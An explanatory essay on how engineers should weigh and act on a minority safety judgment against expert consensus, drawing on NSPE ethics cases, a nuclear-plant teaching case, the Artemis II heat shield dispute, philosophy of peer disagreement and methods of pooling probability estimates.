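# Acting on a minority safety judgment against the consensus of expert colleagues

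## What a minority safety judgment is

A minority safety judgment is an estimate of risk that most qualified colleagues have considered and rejected. For example, an engineer thinks a relief valve is in the wrong place, but colleagues who understand relief valves have looked and disagree, and everyone is sincere. The engineer has to decide what to do before anybody knows who is right. This happens wherever technical people share responsibility for something dangerous, such as a nuclear plant, a bridge, a medical device or, more recently, an advanced AI system.

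*Dissent About Nuclear Safety* (Pritchard, 1992) gives a fictional example for teaching engineering ethics. Alison Turner manages a department at a large commercial nuclear plant and sits on its safety review committee, which approves the documents the plant sends to its regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Routine tests have found poor cooling water flow in the heat exchangers of the containment spray system, which limits the damage from an accident. Sand from the lake has probably blocked them. The flow is slightly below the minimum in the plant's licence, so the committee must approve a written justification for continuing to operate. The justification assumes that the exchangers keep 95% of their original heat transfer capacity, which its writers consider enough. But under the single failure criteria, the plant must also plan for losing one exchanger in an accident, and the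 document does not cover that. Turner wonders whether the plant could cope with such a loss.

Turner is the least senior of the seven people at the meeting. The chair opens by warning that repairs might take a couple of weeks and cost millions. When Turner speaks up, one colleague answers that no commercial plant they know of has ever had to use the system, and that lots of plants do not have one. Another cites the plant's safety record. Mark Reynolds points out that the missing calculation would take perhaps three hours and that it is only half past one, but the others don't pursue it. The committee has always voted unanimously, though no rule requires it. Turner is the last to vote, and everyone before her, including Reynolds, has voted in favour. A "no" from her would not block the approval.

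A peer is a colleague about as well informed and competent as oneself on the particular question, so an excellent electrical engineer may not be a peer on heat transfer. A consensus is the view that most qualified people hold after considering that question. It need not be unanimous, and a show of hands is poor evidence of it. The vote stands at six to nothing when it reaches Turner, but nobody has done the calculation, and one of the six seemed half inclined to ask for it. Her colleagues agree that the calculation is not worth three hours, but they have hardly considered whether the plant could manage with an exchanger down.

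Joseph Ellin argues in *Commentary on "Dissent About Nuclear Safety"* that the unbroken run of unanimous votes is grounds for suspicion. If he were the management, he would find it too good to be true. He also allows that Turner may be inexperienced and worrying about the unlikely failure of a backup system. She cannot easily tell from her position which is the case.

### Managers, fellow experts and concealment

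An engineer can end up alone on a safety question for reasons other than expert disagreement. Clear examples come from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US society whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases, many of them hypothetical. In its Case 84-5, an engineer told a client that a project was dangerous enough to need a full-time representative on site during construction. The client thought this too expensive, and the engineer carried on without one. The board found this unethical because the engineer should have insisted on a representative or stopped work. The client had objected only to the expense, and nobody had disputed the engineer's estimate of the danger.

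Concealment is a different problem, because someone is keeping relevant evidence from the people who must decide. In NSPE's *Public Welfare*, a corporation hires an engineer to help show that its waste will not push a body of water below the legal standard. He concludes that it will and tells the corporation. The corporation ends his contract with full payment, instructs him not to write a report, and then presents data at a public hearing to show that it meets the standard. The board decided that he had to report his findings to the authority. The difficulty in this case is what the engineer owes the client and the public.

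A minority safety judgment is one held by an engineer whose fellow experts have looked at the evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. This is easy to confuse with a management decision, because a manager usually delivers the bad news and cost comes up early. Turner's chair talks about the cost of a shutdown before anyone talks about heat exchangers. Ellin thinks those remarks are out of place, since weighing delay against cost is management's job and the committee is there for its engineering judgment. Still, her colleagues then argue that the system is optional and that the chance of needing it is remote. Those arguments are about risk, and they might be good ones.

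Turner's own suspicions can also blur the line. Henry West's *Commentary on "Dissent About Nuclear Safety"* separates two beliefs she might have about the 95% figure. If she thinks it is an honest overestimate, she has a technical disagreement and needs technical grounds. If she thinks somebody made it up to avoid a shutdown, she is questioning her superiors' integrity. West notes that the refusal to spend three hours on a calculation could push her towards the second belief. It would be a mistake to reach that conclusion too quickly, because busy people who are sure of an answer also decline to check it.

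### The two errors

Either the danger is there or it is not, and the person who suspects it either acts on the judgment or does not.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent, or far smaller than stated |
|---|---|---|
| **The person acts** | Others may prevent the harm; if they do not heed the warning, it is a missed warning | False alarm |
| **The person does not act** | Missed warning | No harm, though nobody has checked |

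A false alarm is a warning of harm where the danger was absent or far smaller than stated. A missed warning is a correct judgment of danger that the person did not voice, or that others did not heed. Both terms refer to the danger itself, not to whether an accident followed, since a weak bridge may stand for decades through luck. Wade L. Robison's *Commentary on "Dissent About Nuclear Safety"* argues similarly that crossing the street without looking is not all right, even for someone who does it all their life and never gets hit.

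A missed warning does the most harm to people who took no part in the discussion, such as the patient on the ventilator, the worker beside the machine, or the family living downstream, while the engineer who kept quiet may suffer no consequences.

A false alarm can harm several parties. If Turner's worry shut the plant down needlessly, the company would pay for the extra fuel and eventually pass the cost on to its customers. Turner might suffer too, since West observes that her superiors could hold an unwarranted concern against her, though they might equally admire her honesty. Designers whose work is criticized can also be seriously harmed. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2010) describes a member who criticized a bridge design and was found by its conduct committee to have spoken without thorough knowledge of the facts. The design firm had dropped further legal action to save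 money and time.

News coverage can also exaggerate a safety concern. In NSPE's *Public Criticism of Bridge Safety*, a renowned structural engineer spends one day looking over a troubled bridge project for a newspaper and reports potential problems in very general terms. The newspaper then reports major safety problems and allegations of incompetence. The engineer later explains that she did not intend her report to be conclusive.

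Some false alarms make people less safe. *Bridge Safety After Earthquake*, a 2025 NSPE opinion, concerns a highway bridge linking a regional hospital, supply depots and earthquake survivors. The engineer sees no serious damage but knows that hidden weaknesses could make the bridge collapse in an aftershock. A full analysis will take weeks, and closing the bridge adds four hours to every delivery of food, water and medicine. The engineer recommends opening it with a weight limit and monitoring. The board approved, counting the delay as a real harm to the public. Keeping the bridge closed until the engineer was certain would have protected people crossing it but harmed those waiting for supplies.

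A dissenter can also be right to object even if the objection later proves mistaken. Pritchard ends by supposing that Turner votes no and later calculations show that one exchanger would have been adequate. Robison argues that her vote was still right, because neither she nor her colleagues could have known the answer when they voted, and her colleagues had not dealt with her objection. Michael Rabins's *Commentary on "Dissent About Nuclear Safety"* adds that a few hours' delay would have been justified in any case, because the plant could then include the calculation in what it sent to the regulator. These arguments are persuasive partly because Turner asks for so little. If she had demanded a two-week shutdown on the same evidence, the false alarm would have been much harder to excuse.

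### What the engineering code requires

The NSPE code of ethics, last revised in 2019, is representative of the codes that engineering societies publish. Its first canon requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. The rule that matters most for a dissenter requires engineers whose judgment is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Other rules restrict engineers to work they are competent to do and require their public technical opinions to be based on knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject.

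The narrower version that the board applied in the 1960s and 1970s required engineers to point out the consequences clearly when a "non-technical authority" overruled them. That wording fits a manager who overrules an engineer. The present rule does not specify who does the overruling, so on its face it also covers Turner, outvoted by six members of a safety committee.

The rule sets no threshold for how sure Turner has to be. It also has no provision for disagreement among equally qualified engineers. That omission is a substantive problem because the duty to notify applies only if the circumstances endanger life, which Turner believes and her colleagues deny. An engineer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of danger can read the rule as requiring a report every time or almost never.

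In an NSPE opinion on a new consumer product, an engineer wanted extra safety tests, although the product had passed the standard ones and no specific standard existed. NSPE's board wrote that there was no black and white standard for such cases, and found the company's refusal to run them not unreasonable.

The nearest it has come to a threshold is in NSPE's *Social Media Criticism*, where an engineer looks over a bridge design informally at a public meeting and then posts a video calling it unsafe. The board held that such a review does not amount to "knowledge of the facts". That sets a minimum for how much one must have looked before speaking publicly. It leaves open how probable the danger must be. (One member of the board dissented, on the ground that the code did not apply to the post at all.)

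NSPE's Case 08-10 shows how the board reasons when the person who sees a danger is not the expert. An experienced engineer at a medical equipment company looks over an infant respirator at a colleague's request. Though he doesn't specialize in respirators, he concludes that a relief valve may be in the wrong place, so that in some circumstances an infant could receive dangerously high pressure. Nobody has reported an incident, and fixing the problem would stop manufacturing for part of a week. He tells the responsible manager, who is not an engineer. A month later he learns that nothing has changed and that hundreds of new respirators are on the market. When he presses again, the manager replies that a design team is still looking into it. The engineer says that without prompt action he will have to report the matter to a federal regulator.

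The board found the threat unethical because he had no particular expertise in the device, had not helped design it, and might not have all the information, while people who presumably did were investigating. It said he should have found out what they were doing, then tried other routes inside the company, and gone outside only if those failed.

The point about expertise is fair, since a non-specialist who spots an apparent flaw has often missed the reason for it. But the board assumed the design team was competent, and its discussion does not weigh the consequences of another month's delay against the loss of part of a week's production. Also, nobody had told this engineer that he was wrong. The specialists had not reached a view, so he had an unanswered question, not yet a minority judgment. The opinion does not address the harder case, in which the design team reports that the valve is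 fine and he still does not believe it.

NSPE's board came closer in Case 79-2, in which a town council asked two engineers to redesign a landfill to rise more than 100 feet higher than first proposed, and they did. A third engineer, who lived in the town, argued publicly that methane would move into neighbouring property and that the site would pollute the groundwater. The board said the two designers would have had to refuse the work if the danger were an accepted fact. Because they sincerely believed otherwise, it treated the dispute as a difference of engineering judgment and found that all three had acted ethically. It drew on an earlier opinion about whether to build one high dam or several low ones, in which it had accepted that there may be "honest differences of opinion among equally qualified engineers" even when they agree on the physical facts.

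The opinion clears the critic of misconduct. He may speak, with restraint and on engineering grounds, and if the town goes ahead, everyone should accept that each engineer followed the code. The opinion does not address whether he has done enough if he is still convinced about the methane.

NSPE's board went further in an older case, 65-12. Engineers at a manufacturer believed that another company's machinery design could kill people nearby, while the designers insisted it was safe. The board called this an apparent honest difference of opinion and recommended sending it to an impartial body of experts. It said the engineers should refuse to work on the machine until they were satisfied, even if they risked losing their jobs. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980, which include the landfill, the dams and this one, may no longer be valid, although the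 board restated the machinery ruling with approval in 1982.

Together, the machinery and respirator cases suggest that the board asks less of an engineer who withholds their own labour than of one who threatens to bring in the regulator. Honest conviction was enough to justify withholding labour, but for the threat the board wanted expertise and a search for remedies inside the company.

A minority judgment can also hold that a risk is smaller than colleagues think. West raises the possibility that Turner finds the single failure criteria excessively cautious, and asks whether anyone would want committee members acting on such opinions. The NSPE code gives engineers a duty to notify when they think their colleagues are too careless, but no matching duty when they think their colleagues are too careful, even though caution can also hurt people, as in the earthquake bridge case. Some difference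 is probably right, because acting on the lower estimate often means removing a precaution that protects somebody else.

The earthquake opinion recounts a case of that kind, Case 00-5, in which a county closed a bridge with rotten pilings and a signed engineering report found that seven of them needed replacing. About 200 residents petitioned to reopen it to limited traffic, and the county commission refused. A public works director then had a retired inspector look at it, though neither man was an engineer, and the bridge reopened with two extra supports and a five-ton limit. Log trucks and tankers crossed it regularly, while school buses took another route.

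## Finding out what the disagreement is about

Turner's committee never realized that its members were arguing about different questions. Her colleagues were arguing about how rarely the plant would need its spray system, while she was arguing about whether the system would cope when needed, so both sides could have been right.

Someone with a minority safety judgment should find out what the disagreement is about before changing their estimate or filing an objection. In an hour's conversation, they and a colleague may find that one of them has not seen a test report, or that they expect the same outcome and disagree only about whether it is good enough. In the second case, another test will not help.

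### Putting estimates on paper

Before discussing the disagreement with colleagues, the dissenter writes down how likely they think the harm is, how it would happen, and what evidence would change their mind.

The probability needs to be for a specific event and period. Colleagues can compare "a 1-in-20 chance that the crew dies on this re-entry" with their own view, which they can't do with "the design is unsafe." A rough guess is enough if the person making it says it is a guess.

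Turner's mechanism is a chain of three events, each with its own probability: an accident that calls for the spray system, the loss of one exchanger, and the other exchanger failing to carry the heat. Suppose she puts these at 1 in 1,000 for the coming year, 1 in 10, and 1 in 2, which makes 1 in 20,000 overall. One colleague accepts her first two figures but thinks the remaining exchanger will almost certainly carry the heat, and puts the chance of failure at 1 in 50. Another shares her doubts about the exchanger but thinks the accident is far rarer, at 1 in 25,000. Both colleagues arrive at 1 in 500,000. The figures are invented, but they show that the totals alone don't reveal where people disagree. The three-hour calculation that Reynolds mentioned could settle Turner's disagreement with the first colleague, but not with the second.

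Useful evidence is a result that somebody could obtain, with a note of roughly how far it would move the estimate. If no such result comes to mind, the objection may not be about probability. It helps to write both down early, because once a result is in, people can easily dismiss it as irrelevant.

Colleagues should then supply the same three things before they see anyone else's. Turner heard six people vote before her turn came, and votes cast that way are a poor guide to what each person thinks. People who dislike giving numbers will often say whether a failure is more or less likely than 1 in 100. The answers may show that colleagues who agree have widely different estimates, or that some of them have never thought about the mechanism.

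### Four kinds of difference

With the estimates side by side, the differences fall into four kinds.

| The two sides differ over | A question that exposes it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Would we still disagree if we had read the same files? | Share the data |
| The model of the failure | Do we expect different results from the same test? | Run the test |
| Acceptable risk | If we agreed on the probability, would we still decide differently? | Take the choice to whoever owns the risk |
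| Who must prove what | If we could learn nothing more, would one of us stop and the other go ahead? | Ask whoever owns the risk to set the standard of proof |

The risk owner is the person or body with authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf, such as a plant's management, a regulator or the head of a space agency. Technical experts do not have that authority through expertise alone. When they disagree, they owe the risk owner a clear account of where they differ, including each side's estimates.

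Working down the table makes sense, since sharing a file takes little effort and a test is usually less trouble than a standoff. Differences over proof are the easiest to miss. Both sides think they are arguing about the evidence, so they keep producing more of it, and each new test reassures one side but seems irrelevant to the other. In Turner's case, the single failure criteria had already put the burden of proof on the plant, which had to show that it could cope.

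Most real disputes involve more than one kind of disagreement. One way to check that the kinds have been sorted correctly is for each side to state the other's position until the other accepts the wording. This is harder than it sounds, as a recent dispute at NASA shows.

### The Artemis II heat shield

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back in April 2026. Their capsule, Orion, returned at nearly 24,000 miles per hour behind a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material that keeps heat from the cabin by gradually charring and wearing away. If the shield fails, the structure beneath can melt and break up. While the crew was still in flight, Chang explained in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* that they had no backup and no means of escape.

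The same design had flown once before, on the uncrewed Artemis I in 2022. The capsule came back intact, with the cabin in the mid-70s Fahrenheit. But charred material had come off the heat shield unexpectedly in more than 100 places, according to NASA's inspector general, quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. The public first saw photographs of the damage in May 2024, in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). At that point engineers were considering changing either the shield or the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

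In December 2024 NASA announced that it had found the cause. Avcoat gives off gas when it is hot. Artemis I had made a "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and comes down again. The heating eased between the dips, so the porous char that would have let the gas out formed too slowly. The shield still produced gas, and pressure built up until the material cracked and pieces broke off.

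Before the flight, engineers tried to reproduce the skip on the ground, but they used far stronger heating than the capsule later met. Under that heating, the porous char formed as it should and the gas escaped, so the test missed the failure.

The evidence for this explanation was good. Engineers ran 121 tests after the flight, cut about 200 samples from the shield, and reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a facility that blasts material with very hot gas. Patches of the shield that happened to be permeable to gas had not cracked. An independent review team under Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, spent three months on the investigation and agreed about the cause.

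The news was awkward for Artemis II, whose shield was already on its capsule. NASA (2024) announced that the mission would fly with it anyway, but that the capsule would come in more steeply and rise much less between its two descents, to shorten the time at high temperature. But none of the new shield was permeable, whereas about 6% of the Artemis I shield had been, according to Wattles (2026) in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*. NASA had made that change before it knew that permeability mattered.

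### What the critics objected to

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat shield researcher and former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. He told the journalist Jeff Wise that the material was too dense to let the gas out, and that NASA had given up the honeycomb of the Apollo shields, which stopped cracks from spreading. The Apollo shield had more than 360,000 small cells of Avcoat, while Orion's had just under 200 large blocks.

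Camarda estimated that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely, which leaves a 1-in-20 chance of disaster. He did not calculate this figure, and Chang called it a hunch. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer outside NASA, put the chance of disaster between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50 in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. Both expected the mission to succeed but thought the chance of failure was far too high, particularly because NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew.

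Dan Rasky, who worked on thermal protection at NASA for more than 30 years, objected on similar grounds after retiring in December 2025. He compared the decision to continuing to drive while pieces come off a tyre. In his view, a shield that sheds large chunks is already on the point of failing, even if the vehicle survives, and nobody can say how much margin remains.

Much of the technical argument concerned the Crack Indication Tool, a computer program NASA's investigators used to judge when Avcoat would start to crack. After a meeting at NASA headquarters in January 2026, Camarda (2026) described the tool's flaws in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*. Engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across, but the shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. The tool accounts for heating but not for vibration, air pressure or moisture absorbed on the launch pad, which can crack the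 uncharred material before the flight begins. Most important, it roughly predicts when a crack will start but not how the crack will grow or when a chunk will come off, and the loss of chunks was what had alarmed everyone after Artemis I.

Camarda also argued that varying the inputs could not make up for this. NASA had run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with different starting values. But the permeability of Avcoat varies by a factor of 1,000 or more within a single block, and a crack changes the permeability, which changes the pressure, which drives the crack. Repeating the calculation cannot account for that feedback if the equations leave it out.

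A chart from the investigation showed that 40 to 45% of the larger chunks came off Artemis I's heat shield during the first burst of heating, before the lull in heating that NASA blamed. Camarda concluded that a different path would do little to prevent the losses, while NASA expected the steeper path to reduce them.

### Where the two sides agreed

Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and a materials specialist, had served on the independent review and started with serious doubts. When Chang asked about Camarda's complaint that NASA had no model of the shield built from the underlying physics, Olivas said Camarda was entirely right, and added that the material's behavior made such a model nearly impossible. He also accepted that the Crack Indication Tool could not predict how cracks grow.

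Camarda wanted NASA to stand down and build a "multi-physics" analysis, which would compute the heating, the gas and the changes in the material together. Camarda brought a retired NASA researcher who had volunteered to write one to the January meeting, but the researcher admitted that it could not predict the loss of chunks either. This was a weakness in Camarda's position, because if NASA had to have such a prediction before it could fly, nobody knew how long that would take.

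Olivas was satisfied by analyses that did not depend on the missing model. NASA had run a bounding analysis, which checks whether the vehicle would survive damage worse than anyone expects. The simulations assumed that whenever part of a block reached a certain temperature, it would crack and a whole layer would pop off. The hole would then heat up faster, and the next layer would come off too. Across many variations of the re-entry, enough of the shield remained. Another analysis removed an entire block and found that the carbon fibre and titanium structure underneath would keep the cabin intact.

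This is a good answer to the complaint about crack growth, because an engineer who assumes the piece is gone doesn't need to predict how it broke off. Olivas was also impressed that the tool's predictions matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that had cracked the Artemis I shield. The Artemis I check is weaker than it sounds, because reproducing a past failure is easier than predicting the next one.

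Camarda did not accept that the analysis was conservative. The tool left out several ways the shield might crack, and engineers can't know that an assumed case is worse than reality without knowing how bad the real damage could be. The best support comes from NASA's own investigation. Before Artemis I, engineers had used more severe heating than the flight would bring, which looks conservative, but the extra severity is why they missed the problem. However, Olivas's cases assumed the damage from the start, whereas the earlier tests could only show damage that the test conditions produced. If the assumed loss of a layer or a whole block really covers the worst that can happen, the cause of the crack matters much less.

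So the main dispute was about the model of the failure, specifically whether the bounding cases covered what the shield could do. A full-scale test under combined loads, or an uncrewed flight on the new path, would have done much to answer that but would have caused further delay. Wattles reported NASA's reply that changing how it made the blocks would have brought uncertainties of its own.

Camarda and Olivas disagreed about what NASA had to prove. Camarda said NASA did not have the data to show that the shield was safe, and cited as a model the Apollo programme's attitude, as Camarda remembered it: "If we can't bound it physically, we don't fly it." On that view, an unexplained mechanism is a reason to stop. Olivas also pressed NASA's engineers to prove their case, and said the engineers were grateful for it, but accepted proof that the capsule would survive the damage without a full explanation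 of how the damage arose. Chang described the central question as how much certainty to require when no definitive answer is available.

The other two kinds of difference were also present but mattered less. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had volunteered on an advisory team, thought the crew was not in danger but still called the risk moderate rather than low. But NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, spoke of "lots of margin to spare", which suggests he did not think he was accepting a 1-in-20 chance of killing the crew. The two sides disagreed mainly about how large the risk was, and they hardly discussed whether 1 in 20 would have been tolerable.

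Unequal access to data is harder to dismiss as a cause of the disagreement. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026), Hill argued that the outside critics did not have all the information, and that even his own review team had needed weeks to understand the problem. Camarda had one day before the January meeting to read hundreds of pages. NASA could have given him the data and time to study it in 2023, when he first asked to help, with little effort compared with flying to the Moon. The remaining disagreement would then have been clearer to everyone. But Olivas had the documents and still agreed with Camarda about what the tool could not do, so lack of access does not explain most of the dispute.

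### The meeting of 8 January 2026

Isaacman, who had recently taken over NASA, called the January meeting to hear dissenting opinions, Wattles reported. It lasted about three hours, and Olivas, Camarda and two journalists attended. A team of NASA specialists presented the analysis behind the decision to fly.

The meeting settled Olivas's last concerns. Olivas texted Reid Wiseman, the mission's commander, expressing confidence that NASA had done a good job of reducing the risk. Camarda left more worried. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda wrote that Isaacman had opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that Camarda had no chance to present the opposing case. Near the end, the specialists described a torch test on the structure beneath the shield. Olivas saw this structure as an extra layer of safety, but Camarda thought that citing it was a desperate last argument,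 since nobody had designed it as a backup.

Camarda also raised a 2019 laboratory test, years before Artemis I, in which Avcoat had cracked and shed material. The others thought the result had been easy to overlook at the time. Camarda took it as evidence that the engineers looked for confirmation and passed over results that didn't fit. Olivas and Camarda could see the same slides and reach opposite conclusions because Olivas was judging whether the analysis covered the damage, while Camarda was judging whether the analysts could be relied on to notice what they had left out.

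That second judgment can become an accusation about motives, and Camarda's statement accuses the programme of stacking the deck. This accusation is worth keeping separate from the technical case, as West advised Turner to do. The Crack Indication Tool has the same limits whether its users were complacent or busy, and Olivas could confirm those limits without accepting any claim about NASA's culture.

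After the meeting, Olivas accepted the decision, but Camarda was still publicly calling the flight a game of Russian roulette (Fortune, 2026). Stahl's report that both former astronauts appeared to accept the decision could easily have misled an outsider. Olivas had also invited worried NASA staff to get in touch and heard from none. Perhaps no one was worried, or perhaps, as Camarda believed, worried staff were afraid to respond. Only separate, private estimates from the engineers could have shown which explanation was right.

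The meeting was better than none, but it mixed explaining a decision with settling a disagreement. An explanation can resolve a disagreement over data. To resolve one over the model, Camarda and the NASA team would have had to agree on a test and each say in advance what result would change their minds. Isaacman was responsible for the question of proof, and he could have told the participants what standard the shield had to meet and why. If the decision was already final, the meeting could do no more than reassure people.

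### After the landing

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. According to NASA, it entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed, so the heat shield met roughly the conditions the engineers had planned for. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed its first data and that the shield had performed as expected.

The safe landing is weak evidence against Camarda's estimate, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 20 expects a safe landing 19 times out of 20. The condition of the shield is more informative. Camarda had predicted that the new path would do little to prevent the losses, and that the less permeable shield would be more prone to them. NASA's finding counts against his prediction and fits the agency's own, which was that the steeper path would reduce the losses. But the finding is NASA's own, and one flight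 cannot rule out luck or an unnoticed difference between the two shields.

The result does not answer Camarda's other objections. The tool still cannot predict how a crack grows, and a shield that performs as expected hardly tests the bounding cases, which concern damage worse than anyone expects. The result also does not show that NASA was entitled to put four people on board before it had tried the new path. That depends on what the agency could reasonably claim to know when the crew launched on 1 April.

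Before the flight, Camarda thought the crew was unlikely to die. Wattles reported that Camarda worried more that a safe return would persuade NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas, who had backed the launch, agreed that people who get lucky tend to credit their own skill. NASA is making the shields for later missions from more permeable Avcoat, so the old material may never fly again, and there may be no second flight to compare with the first.

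## Adjusting an estimate when colleagues disagree

Suppose the engineers have shared their files and worked out what they disagree about, but one still puts the chance of a serious failure at 20% while nine colleagues put it at 1%. The judgment of nine competent people is some evidence that the risk is low, and the engineer at 20% has to decide how much weight to give it.

Philosophers call the question of how to respond to a disagreeing peer the problem of peer disagreement. The conciliatory view is that people should move their estimates towards a peer's when they learn that the peer disagrees. The steadfast view is that they may keep an estimate the evidence supports, even when a peer rejects it. There are good arguments for both views, and which one suits an engineer depends on the case.

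### The restaurant bill and the horse race

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks that the one who got $43 should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

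When two friends calculate a share as $43 and $45, each has to judge who probably made the mistake from information other than the disputed calculation, such as past records or how alert each of them is. The person who got $43 can't use that answer as evidence that the friend slipped, because the friend could use $45 the same way. An engineer can apply this by asking, "Leaving this analysis aside, whom would I have bet on?"

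Sometimes one should still trust one's own estimate over a colleague's. In a variant of the restaurant case, the friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen would barely adjust his estimate, because checking that a share doesn't exceed the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. Likewise, an engineer needn't split the difference with a colleague whose calculation has cooling water leaving a heat exchanger hotter than the steam that heated it.

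Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a precise version of the conciliatory position, called the equal weight view. Before thinking a question through, one can estimate how likely one is to be right if a particular colleague disagrees. On this view, if the colleague does disagree, one should have that much confidence in one's own answer, after allowing for circumstances such as a hot room in which the colleague can't think straight. With a peer, the estimate is 50%.

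Elga supports this with the example of a horse race. Two equally good judges watch the finish, and one sees Horse A win while the other sees Horse B win. Suppose each may reasonably be 70% confident of their own view. After many such disagreements, each could conclude, without checking any results, that the other had made most of the mistakes and was therefore the worse judge. Elga calls this absurd, but an engineer can come to think that everyone else in the department is careless by the same reasoning.

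Under the equal weight view, someone who disagrees with 99 peers should give their own judgment only about a hundredth of the total weight, if the peers judged the question independently. Elga accepts this uncomfortable consequence, and points out that nobody would find it strange if the question were an arithmetic problem.

Real disputes are often less clear-cut than disagreements over arithmetic. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and need not treat her as a peer on it. Engineers rarely disagree so deeply, because they share training, codes and physics. A dissenter who thinks colleagues are wrong about one heat shield usually still trusts them about most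 other things, so Elga would have the dissenter give the colleagues' view significant weight.

A dissenter can justify giving colleagues' judgment less weight if there is evidence about their reliability that does not depend on the dispute itself. Camarda had such evidence in the Artemis II dispute, because NASA's engineers had failed to predict the heat shield's cracking before the first flight. That is a reason to trust their next prediction less, but a weaker reason to distrust Olivas, who came in later as an outside reviewer.

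### Kelly's reply

Kelly has been the best-known critic of the equal weight view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes two people who assess the same substantial evidence about a hypothesis. One gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2, which the evidence supports, and the other misreads the evidence and says 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly objects that the person who read the evidence correctly then has to move as far as the person who misread it, and that the evidence itself no longer affects the answer.

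Another of Kelly's cases should worry any safety committee. The evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but two colleagues misjudge it, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet, follow the equal weight view and settle on 0.8. On that view their confidence is reasonable, even though they have only repeated the same weak considerations to each other.

Christensen accepts that a person who read the evidence correctly may end up with a worse estimate after listening to a peer. Any evidence can mislead, and a colleague's disagreement is evidence that one has made a mistake. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who works out a drug dose and then learns that they were given something that causes 99% of people to make errors in such calculations. The doctor must have the dose checked, even if the calculation was right. By the same reasoning, it is irrational to stick to an answer of $43 when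 17 expert calculators say $45, even if $43 is correct.

Kelly took a harder line in 2005 but now agrees with part of this. In another example, a mathematician finds a genuine proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, and all of them call it unsound. The mathematician should lose some confidence. Kelly's settled position, the total evidence view, is that the original evidence and the colleagues' opinions both count, in proportions that vary. A strong proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts for a long time, but opinions count for more as the number of independent peers grows, and enough of them can overwhelm the original evidence.

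Kelly and the equal weight camp still disagree about a person who has read the evidence correctly but cannot be sure of having done so. Feeling certain doesn't help, because good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside, as Kelly grants. So the steadfast argument is most useful to an engineer who can re-examine the evidence. If there is time to go through the analysis line by line, the engineer can look for the step that colleagues got wrong, or be shown a mistake of their own. Once somebody finds the error, the group no longer needs to consider how many people hold each view.

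The conciliatory argument is strongest when colleagues cannot examine each other's reasoning, perhaps because all ten have only the same blurred X-ray of a weld to go on, or because a decision is due in an hour. If one engineer disagrees with the other nine and has no reason apart from the dispute to think the others are worse at reading welds, keeping an estimate of 20% amounts to assuming that the other nine misread the X-ray.

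Turner, who sits on the nuclear plant's safety committee, is closer to Kelly's side. Her colleagues had hardly considered the loss of a heat exchanger, so their votes are weak evidence about it. But she still has good reason to give full weight to their opinions on how rare accidents are.

Someone who adjusts their private estimate can keep arguing. Christensen allows that inquiry may go better when people explore and defend a variety of answers. An engineer can think the real risk is probably about 3% and still argue for 20% as strongly as the evidence permits, as long as listeners know that 3% is the engineer's own estimate. Lowering an estimate is also different from following the principle of conformity, which is a rule about when someone who could act alone should defer to the group.

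### Turning ten opinions into one number

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated formula. The simplest formula is the plain average. If one engineer estimates 20% and nine others each estimate 1%, the average is (20 + 9 × 1) / 10, or 2.9%.

The other common formula averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The formula averages the natural logarithms of each person's odds and converts the result back into a probability. The logarithm is −1.386 for the engineer at 20% and −4.595 for each of the others at 1%. The average is −4.274, or a probability of about 1.4%.

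The formulas differ most when somebody gives a very small estimate. If the nine had said one in a million, the plain average would still be 2%, because it can never fall below a tenth of the highest estimate. Log-odds pooling would give about 1 in 290,000. It reflects the large difference of opinion between 1% and one in a million, but a single estimate of zero makes the pooled result zero, whatever the others say. The plain average is the more cautious choice when the majority may have missed something altogether. Log-odds pooling suits people who have all understood the problem and differ only in how they weigh it.

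Both formulas treat the ten people as ten independent opinions. Suppose the nine colleagues all took their 1% from the same thermal analysis. If the analysis has a mistake, all nine are wrong, so it makes more sense to count them as one opinion. If they worked in three teams of three, each with its own analysis, they might count as three.

| How the nine colleagues reached 1% | Opinions pooled | Plain average | Log-odds pooling |
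|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate analyses | 10 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Three separate analyses | 4 | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| One shared analysis | 2 | 10.5% | 4.8% |

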